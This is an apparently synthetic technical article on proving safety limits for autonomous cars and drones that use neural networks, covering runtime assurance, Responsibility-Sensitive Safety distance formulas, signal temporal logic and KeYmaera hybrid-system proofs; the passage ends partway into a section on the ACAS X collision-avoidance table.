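# Combining formal verification with learned components in safety-critical autonomous systems

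## The parts of an autonomous vehicle and what can be proved about them

An autonomous vehicle is a car, aircraft or drone whose software does some or all of the work of a driver or pilot. A growing share of that software comes from machine learning. Engineers collect examples and run a training procedure that adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until its outputs fit the examples. A *learned component* is a part of the system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Such components can pick out a cyclist in a camera image, a job that hand-written rules did poorly, but nobody can tell by looking at the weights what the network will output for an image outside its training data.

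*Formal verification* means mathematically proving that every behaviour of a model of a system satisfies a stated property. Chip makers have relied on it for decades. Nobody can prove a large driving network correct in full, yet the vehicle that uses it must stay within certain limits, such as a minimum distance to the car in front or, for a drone, a fence line it may not cross. Engineers therefore have to guarantee those limits without a full proof of the network.

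### From sensors to motors

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical software of a self-driving car as a pipeline. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), wheel encoders and satellite receivers supply raw data. A localisation module works out where the car is on a map. Perception identifies objects in the data and estimates their positions and velocities, and prediction forecasts where they will move over the next several seconds. Planning then computes a trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

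Learned components can be used at any of these stages. Perception relies on them most, and prediction and planning increasingly use them too. Control has stayed more conventional. According to *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), cars commonly follow the planned trajectory using one of two older methods, PID control or model predictive control. An engineer can analyse both on paper. A PID controller computes its command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Model predictive control uses equations of motion to repeatedly solve a small optimisation problem over the next few seconds.

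Some manufacturers have done away with the stages. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single neural network between the cameras and the car's actuators, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. They report that such end-to-end systems had begun to beat modular ones on performance and passenger comfort by 2024–2025. The change makes proofs harder, though, because a separate program can check a list of objects and distances passed between two modules, and a fully end-to-end network need not produce such a list.

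Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design between the two. One learned encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a slower vision-language model handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle by the road. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. Waymo (2026) still describes this arrangement. The company trains the whole model end to end but keeps explicit representations of objects and road elements inside it, partly so that it can check the outputs while the car drives. A separate onboard layer then verifies each trajectory the model generates. Waymo calls this layer rigorous but doesn't explain what it checks or whether anything about it has been proved.

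A drone's chain is similar, but more of the work happens in the parts that run fastest. In PX4, an open-source autopilot, an estimator combines sensor readings into the vehicle's state, such as its tilt. A navigator supplies targets. A controller compares a target position with the estimated one and outputs the tilt and thrust needed to close the gap, and a mixer translates a demand such as "turn right" into a command for each motor. Most drivers for the inertial sensors take a thousand samples a second and publish results 250 times a second, while the navigator runs far more slowly. A drone that navigates between trees adds cameras or depth sensors and a planner.

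Li, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *FLYINGTRUST*, sort quadrotor navigation methods by which of these blocks a network replaces: perception alone, perception with planning, control, planning with control, or everything. They note that learned controllers can outperform hand-tuned ones on some measures but have few formal stability guarantees, and that hard safety constraints are difficult to enforce in end-to-end designs. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) replaced the PX4 autopilot's entire cascade of controllers with one network that takes a target position and outputs motor speeds. PX4's documentation, *Neural Network Control*, marks both of the autopilot's neural flight modules as experimental. Mixed designs are common in research. The robots in *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (2026) combine map-based planning and learned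 navigation with a *safety filter*, a component that changes an unsafe command into a safe one. Their filter works directly from depth measurements.

### The vocabulary of a proof

Most of the definitions use the same example. A car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle in its lane and must not hit it. Its brakes guarantee a deceleration of 6 m/s², and it can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s².

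The *state* is the set of numbers that, together with future commands, determines what happens next. Here it consists of the distance to the obstacle and the speed. The *plant* is the physical vehicle and its surroundings, which engineers describe with equations of motion. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) writes these equations in the general form dx/dt = F(x, u), where x is the state, u is the command, and F gives the rate at which the state changes. For the car, the distance shrinks at a rate equal to the speed, and the speed changes at a rate equal to the commanded acceleration.

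The *closed loop* is the controller and plant together, each affecting the other over time. A safety claim about a controller alone is incomplete, because a controller that stops one car in time may stop another with worn brakes too late. Li and colleagues built their benchmark around this dependence on the plant. They simulated navigation algorithms on 36 quadrotor designs in seven scenes, and success varied with both the airframe and the shape of the scene.

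A *specification* is the property to prove or monitor, written in a language with exact meaning. "Keep a safe distance" is too vague to be a specification, but Hobbs and colleagues give an exact one for two aircraft in formation, which requires that the distance between them never be less than 30 metres.

A vehicle can meet its specification now and still be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It satisfies the rule against collisions because it has not hit anything, but no command available to it will prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the set of states that obey the rule now from a smaller set S within it that the vehicle, once inside, never leaves under a given controller. Membership of S is an *invariant*, a condition that stays true once it is true. In symbols, if the state x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for every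 later time t. As a trivial example, if a parked car's controller holds the brake on, "speed is zero" is true now and remains true. The *safety envelope* is the set of states from which the vehicle can still obey the rule, or the set of commands in each state that allow it to do so.

The *reachable set* contains all the states the system can get to from given starting states. For example, a drone with a top speed of 5 m/s in still air can travel at most 10 metres in two seconds. If the fence is more than 10 metres away, no sequence of commands can take the drone across it in that time, so the proof doesn't require predicting which commands a network will issue.

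### Testing against proof

Testing checks a system's results on chosen inputs, while a proof covers every input of a stated kind. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, which suggests that it is always prime, but at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. We can prove without any trials that n² + n + 41 is always odd. Since n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, the total is an even number plus 41.

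Engineers have long been able to rely on testing because physical things are mostly continuous. A beam that holds ten tonnes, and then twelve, will hold eleven. Neogi (2024), in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation, contrasts this with learned components, where a limited set of tests gives no compelling evidence about behaviour under all conditions. The required reliability makes testing harder still. Commercial aviation accepts a catastrophic failure only if it is "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues put at about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need more than a hundred thousand years to fly a billion hours.

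Testing becomes proof only when there are few enough inputs to try them all. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for small networks that replace tables of aircraft collision-avoidance advice. They compared each network with its table at every point of a grid and stored a correction wherever the two disagreed. This ensures that the corrected network matches the table at the grid points, but does not by itself prove anything about the inputs between them. A car's camera can produce far too many different images to test this way.

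A proof covers only what somebody put into the model, whereas a test drive exposes the car to real rain and glare whether or not anyone thought of them. Neogi calls testing indispensable for this technology but insufficient, and that seems right.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

Aviation has an established way to gain confidence in conventional software, the DO-178C standard. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, summarizes the standard's aim as showing that the software implements its requirements "and nothing else". Showing that the software does nothing else is the hard part, and two practices help with this.

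Traceability means that each piece of code can be linked to a written requirement. If the software must sound an alarm below 500 feet, a reviewer can point to the comparison in the code that triggers it. A line with no matching requirement has to be explained or removed.

To measure coverage, engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test reached may do something nobody asked for. A demanding form of coverage, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself (*Testing Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). Suppose the software brakes when an obstacle is near *and* the car is moving. In one test both conditions are true, and the software must brake. In two more tests, a different condition is false each time, and the software must not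 brake.

When a neural network replaces that code, the program on board is a short loop that multiplies, adds and passes results on. The loop is the same whether the training went well or badly, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights. Every input runs through practically all of the loop. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage, which makes the measure uninformative. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* proposed substitute criteria for networks, modelled on MC/DC. Six years later, Neogi still found it unclear what coverage means for a learned component.

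Traceability fails for a simpler reason. In ordinary engineering, a designer derives detailed requirements from general ones and can explain each link between them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) says that with a learned component "those links are broken". A network may have thousands of weights (driving networks have many more), and no reviewer can say which requirement a given weight serves. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft aviation standard for machine learning from SAE International and EUROCAE, makes the same diagnosis.

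Conventional checks can still show that the hardware and the loop faithfully compute the network they were given, but not that it was the right network. Regulators have also accepted a learned component where little depends on it. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot, for which the company and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. Proofs about a network require the fixed kind, because a proof about one set of weights no longer applies once the weights change.

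### Proving the component or bounding it

That leaves two strategies for holding a hard limit with a network in the loop.

One approach is to verify the learned component itself. A network is an exact mathematical function, so a verification program can try to prove that every input in some range leads to an acceptable output, or that the closed loop never leaves its safety envelope. This has worked for small networks, but it is hard to scale. Christensen and colleagues note that the computation Reluplex, an early verification program, needs grows exponentially with the size of the network, and they cite a later comparison in which no tool was both scalable and complete (able to settle every question put to it). Proof also needs a specification. An engineer can write down that an aircraft should not turn towards a nearby intruder, but nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels contain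 a pedestrian. The method therefore suits compact controllers with a handful of numerical inputs much better than it suits perception.

The other strategy is to limit the network's effects while the vehicle runs, without proving anything about the network itself. A *runtime monitor* is software that checks during operation whether the network or the vehicle meets a stated condition. When necessary, a simpler, trusted component overrides or corrects the network. Engineers call this design *runtime assurance*. Its main attraction, as Hobbs and colleagues argue, is that the safety argument does not depend on what is inside the network. Engineers can enlarge or retrain the network without repeating the proof, which covers only the monitor and the trusted component.

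Cofer demonstrated this with a taxiing aircraft. A network estimated the centreline's position from camera images, and the steering followed that estimate. The team deliberately trained the network only on morning images, then ran it at four in the afternoon. Monitors using satellite positioning, inertial sensors and conventional image processing independently estimated how far the aircraft had strayed, and the system slowed or stopped the aircraft before it could leave the pavement.

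Bounding also has a weakness, which Cofer raises by asking whether anyone can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network they guard. This is possible for staying on a taxiway, but it is hard to see how to do it for driving considerately through a crowd. Stopping is not always harmless either, and the taxiing design had to avoid needless halts on the runway. If the monitor gets the distance to an obstacle from a neural network, the trusted part of the system again contains an unproved component. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor should increase confidence in a system whose main controller already deserves some, not replace that confidence.

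Both strategies end in a proof about a model. As Neogi puts it, a learned component may be safe in one system and unsafe in another, so safety is not an intrinsic property of the component. The argument has to show that the component's specification and the assumptions about its surroundings together imply the safety requirement, and someone has to check both the component and the assumptions.

The guarantee for the car depends on several assumptions. The sensors must detect the obstacle and measure its distance to within a known error. The brakes must deliver 6 m/s² on this road surface and with this load. The obstacle must stay where it is, and no other driver may cut in ahead of it. Engineers write many such conditions into the *operational design domain*, the stated roads, weather, speeds or airspace in which the system is meant to work. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no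 longer applies when the real vehicle differs too much from the model. One remedy they describe is to include the uncertainty in the model, for instance by using a range of braking strengths instead of a single number. The proof must then hold for the worst value in the range, so the wider the range, the earlier the car must brake.

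## Writing the safety limit as a formula

Nobody can prove "do not crash" until it is written as an exact statement. For the car approaching a stationary obstacle, the statement follows from simple physics. A car that brakes at a constant deceleration B from speed v stops after v/B seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2B) metres. If d is the distance to the obstacle, the car can still stop in time exactly when

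d ≥ v²/(2B)

At 15 m/s with guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², the right-hand side is 225/12, or 18.75 m. Because speed is squared, the car needs 75 m at 30 m/s. A program can check the condition from two measurements and one constant. The condition defines the car's safety envelope, so it is stricter than requiring only that d stay above zero. Limits for aircraft and drones are also inequalities, which describe protected volumes around other aircraft or geofences.

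### Two moving cars

In traffic the obstacle is usually another car, which may be moving now and braking hard a moment later. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and meant RSS as a mathematical reading of the legal duty to take reasonable care. For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

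d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)}

The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ, the response time before the rear car starts to brake;
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- b_min, the braking that the rear car guarantees;
- b_max, the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The formula covers the case where the front car brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car is speeding up. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third is its stopping distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, which is subtracted because the front car keeps moving forward while it brakes.

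Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The terms are 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25, so the rear car must stay about 40.4 m behind. That is about two seconds of travel, which matches the usual rule of thumb for drivers. Most of the distance comes from the difference between the two braking rates, since the gap would still have to be 25 m if the rear car reacted instantly.

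A system that does not plan for the car ahead to brake can let the gap become dangerously small, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) show in *Vision Zero*. Many emergency braking systems act on time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. If a car at 10 m/s follows one at 9.99 m/s, a system that acts two seconds before collision will do nothing until the gap is 2 cm.

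The RSS formula can itself miss collisions, because it compares only the points where the two cars stop. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car partway through the manoeuvre even when its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. If the braking figures in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car reacts late and closes in by almost 1.9 m before its speed drops to that of the front car, so a gap of one metre would end in a crash. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the original rule with a theorem prover, and their proof explicitly assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max.

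### Sideways distance, proper response and blame

RSS treats sideways distance in much the same way. It assumes that two cars accelerate towards each other for the response time and then brake sideways until neither is moving sideways. The gap left between them must be at least a small margin μ. If the limits on sideways acceleration and braking are both 1 m/s² and the response time is again half a second, two cars side by side with no sideways speed can each drift 25 cm, so they need 50 cm plus μ between them.

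A situation counts as dangerous only when both the lengthwise and the sideways distance are too small. Cars in neighbouring lanes are often too close lengthwise, and cars in the same lane are always too close sideways, but neither is a problem alone. In a dangerous situation, each car must make a *proper response*, which depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car drifts towards another alongside it, the drifting car must stop moving sideways. If a rear car comes too close to the car in front, for ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that it must brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

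The rules do not require the front car to speed up when someone approaches from behind, though that might help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left this out deliberately, because a car between a braking leader and a fast follower would then have to brake and accelerate at once. Without such conflicts, a car can work out its duty towards each neighbour separately and obey the strictest, which also keeps the proof manageable. They show, one dangerous moment at a time, that proper responses either end the danger or stop the cars before they touch, so there would be no collisions if every road user complied.

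Not every road user will respond properly, so RSS also includes a rule for blame. A car is responsible for a collision if it failed to make its proper response, even if it had right of way. For example, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop.

This notion of blame is the weaker part of the scheme. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment around a stopped vehicle, and the car behind it cannot swerve and hits the vehicle. RSS lets the follower assume that the car ahead was keeping its own safe distance, so the follower is not to blame, and the car that swerved was not in the collision. The 2017 paper concedes that nobody is clearly responsible. RSS also judges conduct from the moment the situation became dangerous, but *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that delays can make this moment differ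 between the two cars, and that it is not obvious that every accident has one. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that breaking the rule can do good. For instance, a driver who brakes harder than b_max to avoid hitting a child would be at fault if the car behind then hit the driver's car. These problems do not affect the distance formula, which engineers can use without the theory of blame.

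### Rules about time

The distance formula applies at a single instant, but a rule such as "brake until the gap is safe again" covers a stretch of time. Engineers write such rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Signal temporal logic (STL) is the version for measured quantities that change over time. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use STL in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* to describe traffic situations for testing, and a language model drafts the formulas. The basic statements in these formulas compare a threshold with a quantity such as the distance along the lane from the front of one car to the rear of another.

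Take the rule that the gap may fall below 40 m, but must recover within three seconds. In STL, checked over the first three seconds of a drive, it is

G[0,3] F[0,3] (gap > 40)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", and the brackets hold times in seconds. So at every moment from 0 to 3 s, the gap must exceed 40 m at some point in the following 3 s.

STL also defines a number, the *robustness*, that measures how well a recorded drive (a *trace*) satisfies the rule. For "gap > 40", it is the gap minus 40. "Eventually" takes the largest value in its interval, and "always" takes the smallest. Similarly, "or" takes the largest of the values it combines, "and" takes the smallest, and "not" flips the sign. The table applies this to a made-up drive in which another car cuts in ahead.

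| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 46 | 43 | 38 | 37 | 39 | 42 | 45 |
| Gap minus 40 | 6 | 3 | −2 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Largest value in the next 3 s | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | | | |

The smallest number in the last row is 2, so the drive satisfies the rule with 2 m to spare. Under the stricter rule that the gap must always exceed 40 m, the robustness would be −3, the smallest number in the row above, so the drive would fail by 3 m.

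The robustness score is useful for testing because a search program can use it to move step by step towards situations in which the car fails, which it could not do with a plain yes or no. When a rule mentions both metres and metres per second, taking the minimum compares unlike quantities, so Zeng and colleagues first divide each quantity by a typical size. Robustness also reflects only the worst moment, so a car that is 3 m too close for an instant gets the same score as one that is 3 m too close for a minute.

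### Strict numbers or flowing traffic

The strength of an RSS guarantee depends on the values chosen for its parameters. The main criticism is that values strict enough for real safety would slow traffic to a crawl, while looser ones would guarantee little. The table uses the example above to test this roughly, assuming that all cars are 5 m long and drive at 20 m/s, separated by exactly the minimum gap.

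| Assumption | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |
| Front car never brakes harder than 5 m/s² | 25.4 m | 2,370 |
| Rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s² | 205.8 m | 340 |

The third row allows 50% more cars on the road than the first. But if the front car does brake at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 11 m/s, or 40 km/h. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply because the front car braked harder than assumed.

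Koopman and colleagues, one of whom worked for Mobileye's parent company Intel, calculated the minimum gap for a wider range of braking rates at 25 m/s. If the front car can brake at up to 1 g (9.81 m/s²) and the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more, the gap is about 40 m. On ice, where the rear car may manage only 0.05 g, it is 695 m. A car that always kept the larger distance would be safe but, in their words, "quite annoying on the road". A front car with better tyres or brakes can also exceed 1 g.

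Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognized this problem in 2017, writing that without a limit on b_max, a car would have to treat every car ahead as if it stood still, which would make normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set reasonable values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. In *Vision Zero*, they add that a good driver prepares for unexpected but reasonable events and ignores unreasonable ones. They also propose braking earlier and more gently, so that the system rarely disturbs the driver or surprises the driver behind. They estimate that this could prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, assuming sensors and other equipment fail in fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations.

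Gentle braking makes the ride smoother and false alarms less harmful, but it does not shorten the gap. If the brakes take a full second to build up to 4 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs almost 10 m more to stop than if they act at once. The reply on traffic flow therefore depends mainly on choosing moderate parameter values, which concedes the critics' point. RSS cannot remove the trade-off, but it does express it in a handful of published parameters that a regulator can argue about, which seems to me its main merit.

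A car does not have to keep the longest distance everywhere. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small pieces, such as "dry, flat motorway" and "hill with possible ice", and proving a separate distance for each. The car then keeps 695 m only where it has to. The uncertainty is then whether the car has picked the right piece, and it should switch to the icy one before a bridge in near-freezing weather, without waiting to feel the tyres slip. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, describes another option, which is to count swerving as a proper response alongside braking. This considerably weakens the condition a car has to meet. A car that is closer than the RSS distance may still be able to avoid a crash. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult test situations, therefore replaces the RSS distance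 with a less cautious version that is closer to the physical limit.

### Agreeing on what others may do

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard for what an automated car must assume about other road users. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022) defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each kind of road user in a set of common situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view, the standard lists the aspects of motion that a developer has to bound. A car that follows another must assume some maximum for the leader's braking, which is b_max in RSS. A car that passes a cyclist needs bounds on the cyclist's sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time.

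The standard lists the bounds but leaves developers and regulators to set their values. German rules already allow a car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using this value in the earlier example lengthens the gap from 40.4 to 45.4 m. Bounds for pedestrians are harder to set. In the studies that the working group reviewed, average pedestrian speeds at crossings ranged from 1.5 to about 1.9 m/s, while the fastest runner reached 12.4 m/s. A car that assumed every pedestrian might run that fast would hardly move. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives bounds for four situations from recorded traffic, but someone still has to decide how rare a behaviour must be before a car may ignore it.

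The standard's scope statement, on the IEEE working group's *WG* page, excludes errors of perception and prediction and disclaims any guarantee of overall safety. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard sets no test of conformity and does not say how the automated car itself should behave. Two conforming cars may therefore be unsafe together, for example if one maker assumes that nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s² and another builds cars that brake at 8 m/s². *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard also leaves open how the assumptions should change with the operational design domain. Some of these gaps are now getting attention. According to IEEE (2026), the working group published step-by-step guidance, IEEE 3321, in April 2025 and an amendment with more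 situations and road users in May 2026.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof that a system meets its specification does not show that the specification is right. One common error is to leave out a hazard. Koopman and colleagues describe a car that follows another into a steep, icy valley at a generous distance. The front car slides through the bottom and up the far side, then slides back down into the car behind. The following-distance formula has no term for a front car that moves backwards. RSS has a separate rule for cars that move towards each other, but if an engineer had copied only the first formula, the proof would be valid and the cars would still collide. The stopping-distance condition at the start of this section similarly leaves out traffic behind the car.

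Unit errors are harder to notice. Suppose the software expects speed in km/h and converts it, but the sensor already reports m/s. The software then treats 15 m/s as 15 km/h and requires a gap of 1.4 m where the car needs 18.75 m. A theorem about numbers without units still holds. A mistake in the formula can be even harder to notice. If the ρ² is missing from the second term of the RSS distance, the formula adds an acceleration to a length. With a response time of half a second and a = 2 m/s², the result is 0.75 m too long, so no test would end in a crash. With a response time of two seconds, it is 3 m too short. Checking that every term is in metres catches this mistake.

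Other assumptions hold on most days. Guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² is reasonable on dry asphalt. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², the car in the running example needs 112.5 m to stop, six times the distance in its specification. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that sensors must detect obstacles earlier in rain and snow because braking takes longer. It also points to a more basic assumption, that perception detects the car ahead. If it doesn't, RSS cannot guarantee that the rear car won't hit that car.

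Simulation can reveal some of these errors before the model is used in a real car. Strauss and Mitsch translate their formal model of RSS into a Python program and run it in simulated traffic. If they have not yet proved the model, any crash is a counterexample they can use to correct the formulas.

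## Proving that a control rule keeps the limit

The car in the running example can still stop before the obstacle when d ≥ v²/(2B), but this condition doesn't specify what the car should do next. Because the software makes decisions only at intervals, a car that meets the condition by a centimetre might accelerate for half a second before the next decision. It would then hit the obstacle even if it braked fully. Engineers therefore need a rule for choosing commands and a proof that a car following the rule always stays inside its safety envelope.

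### Motion and decisions in one model

A computer-controlled car's position and speed change continuously, while its software changes the commanded acceleration in jumps. Engineers call a model that includes both kinds of change a *hybrid system*. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) describes how to write such a system as a short program and prove statements about it in *differential dynamic logic*. KeYmaera, like its successor KeYmaera X, is a theorem prover for this logic. It checks each step of a proof and finds many steps automatically.

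The programs combine a few kinds of instruction:

- a := −B sets the acceleration to −B;
- α ∪ β runs either α or β, and a proof has to cover both;
- ?Q continues if Q is true and otherwise discards the run;
- {x′ = f(x) & Q} lets x change according to a differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true;
- α* repeats α any number of times.

Writing [α] in front of a condition means that the condition holds after every possible run of α. For the car, the safety claim is

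(v ≥ 0 and v² ≤ 2Bd) → [(control; c := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, c′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 and c ≤ T})*] d ≥ 0

where "control" is short for

a := −B ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) ∪ (?C; a := A)

In words, the car starts from a state in which it can still stop. In each cycle the software may brake at B, keep the car still if it has already stopped, or accelerate at A if some condition C holds. The clock c then resets to zero, and the car moves for at most T seconds before the software decides again. The claim is that the distance to the obstacle never falls below zero.

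In their first model of a car approaching a stop sign, Quesel and colleagues assume that the software reacts at the exact moment the car must brake. Such models are often easier to verify. Real software checks periodically, for instance every 50 milliseconds, which is why the model above has a clock.

### Deriving the condition for accelerating

If the car accelerates for a whole cycle, it covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT. It must still be able to stop from that speed in the distance that remains. So C has to be

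d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

This is the RSS following distance for a stationary car in front, with the cycle length as the response time. At 15 m/s, with B = 6 m/s² and A = 2 m/s², braking alone takes 18.75 m. The car needs 19.8 m of clear road if the software decides every 50 milliseconds, 29.1 m if every half second, and 40.1 m if every second.

The proof must still cover any number of cycles. Checking them one by one is impossible, so it uses induction with v² ≤ 2Bd as the invariant. The invariant must hold at the start and imply the safety limit, and each cycle must preserve it. It holds at the start by assumption. It implies the limit because v² is never negative, so d cannot be negative either.

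To see that each cycle preserves it, consider the margin m = 2Bd − v², which must not fall below zero. Since d changes at the rate −v and v changes at the rate a, the margin changes at the rate −2Bv − 2va, or

−2v(B + a)

The margin stays constant while the car stands still or brakes at exactly B (a = −B). It grows if the brakes are stronger than guaranteed.

When the car accelerates, the margin shrinks until the end of the cycle, when the distance is d − vT − AT²/2 and the speed is v + AT. Condition C is the requirement that the margin be at least zero at that point. If the software makes its next decision before the full time T has passed, the margin has shrunk less. Every cycle therefore preserves the invariant, and so does any number of cycles. A gentler command than A uses up less of the margin, so whenever C holds the software may choose any acceleration between −B and A.

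The table shows the motion of a car that starts 60 m from the obstacle. Its software decides every half second and accelerates whenever the rule allows.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Distance needed to accelerate (m) | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.00 | 15 | 18.75 | 29.1 | accelerate |
| 0.5 | 52.25 | 16 | 21.33 | 32.3 | accelerate |
| 1.0 | 44.00 | 17 | 24.08 | 35.8 | accelerate |
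| 1.5 | 35.25 | 18 | 27.00 | 39.3 | brake |
| 2.0 | 27.00 | 15 | 18.75 | 29.1 | brake |
| 2.5 | 20.25 | 12 | 12.00 | 20.3 | brake |
| 3.0 | 15.00 | 9 | 6.75 | 13.1 | accelerate |

From 1.5 s to 3 s, the car always has 8.25 m more than it needs to stop, because braking at B leaves this margin unchanged. If it continues this way, it lurches forward a few more times and stops 25 cm from the obstacle, so it keeps the limit, though the ride would be very uncomfortable.

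KeYmaera's proofs have the same structure. The prover splits a choice into separate cases, applies induction to the loop, and either solves the differential equations or reasons about rates of change as above. This leaves statements about real numbers, which an algorithm can always decide in principle, though the time it needs can grow doubly exponentially. No program can settle every question about hybrid systems, so people often supply the invariant. The prover can then finish the proof for a simple system. *ARCH-COMP25 Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving* (Mitsch, 2025) gives a small car model with the invariant written next to the loop, and its automated proof script is the single word "auto". Because the car's proof uses letters instead of numbers, it holds for every positive A, B and T and doesn't have to be repeated for a car with better brakes.

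### Leaving the choice open

The car's rule is a *control envelope*, a rule that permits many commands, all provably safe. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* that this lets a designer pursue other goals without changing the safety proof. For example, an envelope can hold a train to its speed limit while a separate program minimises fuel use. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) give an envelope for a car following another. The car may always brake fully, may hold its speed relative to the car in front under one condition, and may choose any acceleration within its limits under another. A learned component can then balance comfort against keeping up with traffic within these bounds.

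The running example can also have a middle level. At 15 m/s, holding a steady speed for half a second requires only 26.25 m, so between 26.25 m and 29.1 m the car may keep its speed but not accelerate at 2 m/s².

An envelope that permits no command in some state can still be proved to keep the limit. The logic discards runs that fail a test, so no runs continue from that state, and any claim about them is trivially true. The car's rule avoids this problem because braking is always available. Kabra and colleagues' method requires that at least one command always be permitted.

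Their method also finds envelopes automatically. *CESAR* (2023) describes an earlier version, in which an engineer sketches a controller and leaves blanks for conditions like C. The conditions that fill the blanks come from solving a game that the controller wins by staying safe and its surroundings win by making it unsafe.

### Checking an optimised table against a proof

The car's rule was simple enough to derive and prove in one step, but ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners, was not. The FAA developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, which large passenger aircraft already had to carry. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. It gives pilots only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more".

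The system takes its advice from a table. To build the table, the designers modelled how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and set a large penalty for a near mid-air collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. A computer then worked out the best trade-off. The table scores every possible advisory at about 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advice. In flight, the system interpolates between these points and picks the advisory with the highest score. The table resembles a learned component in that nobody wrote its individual entries.

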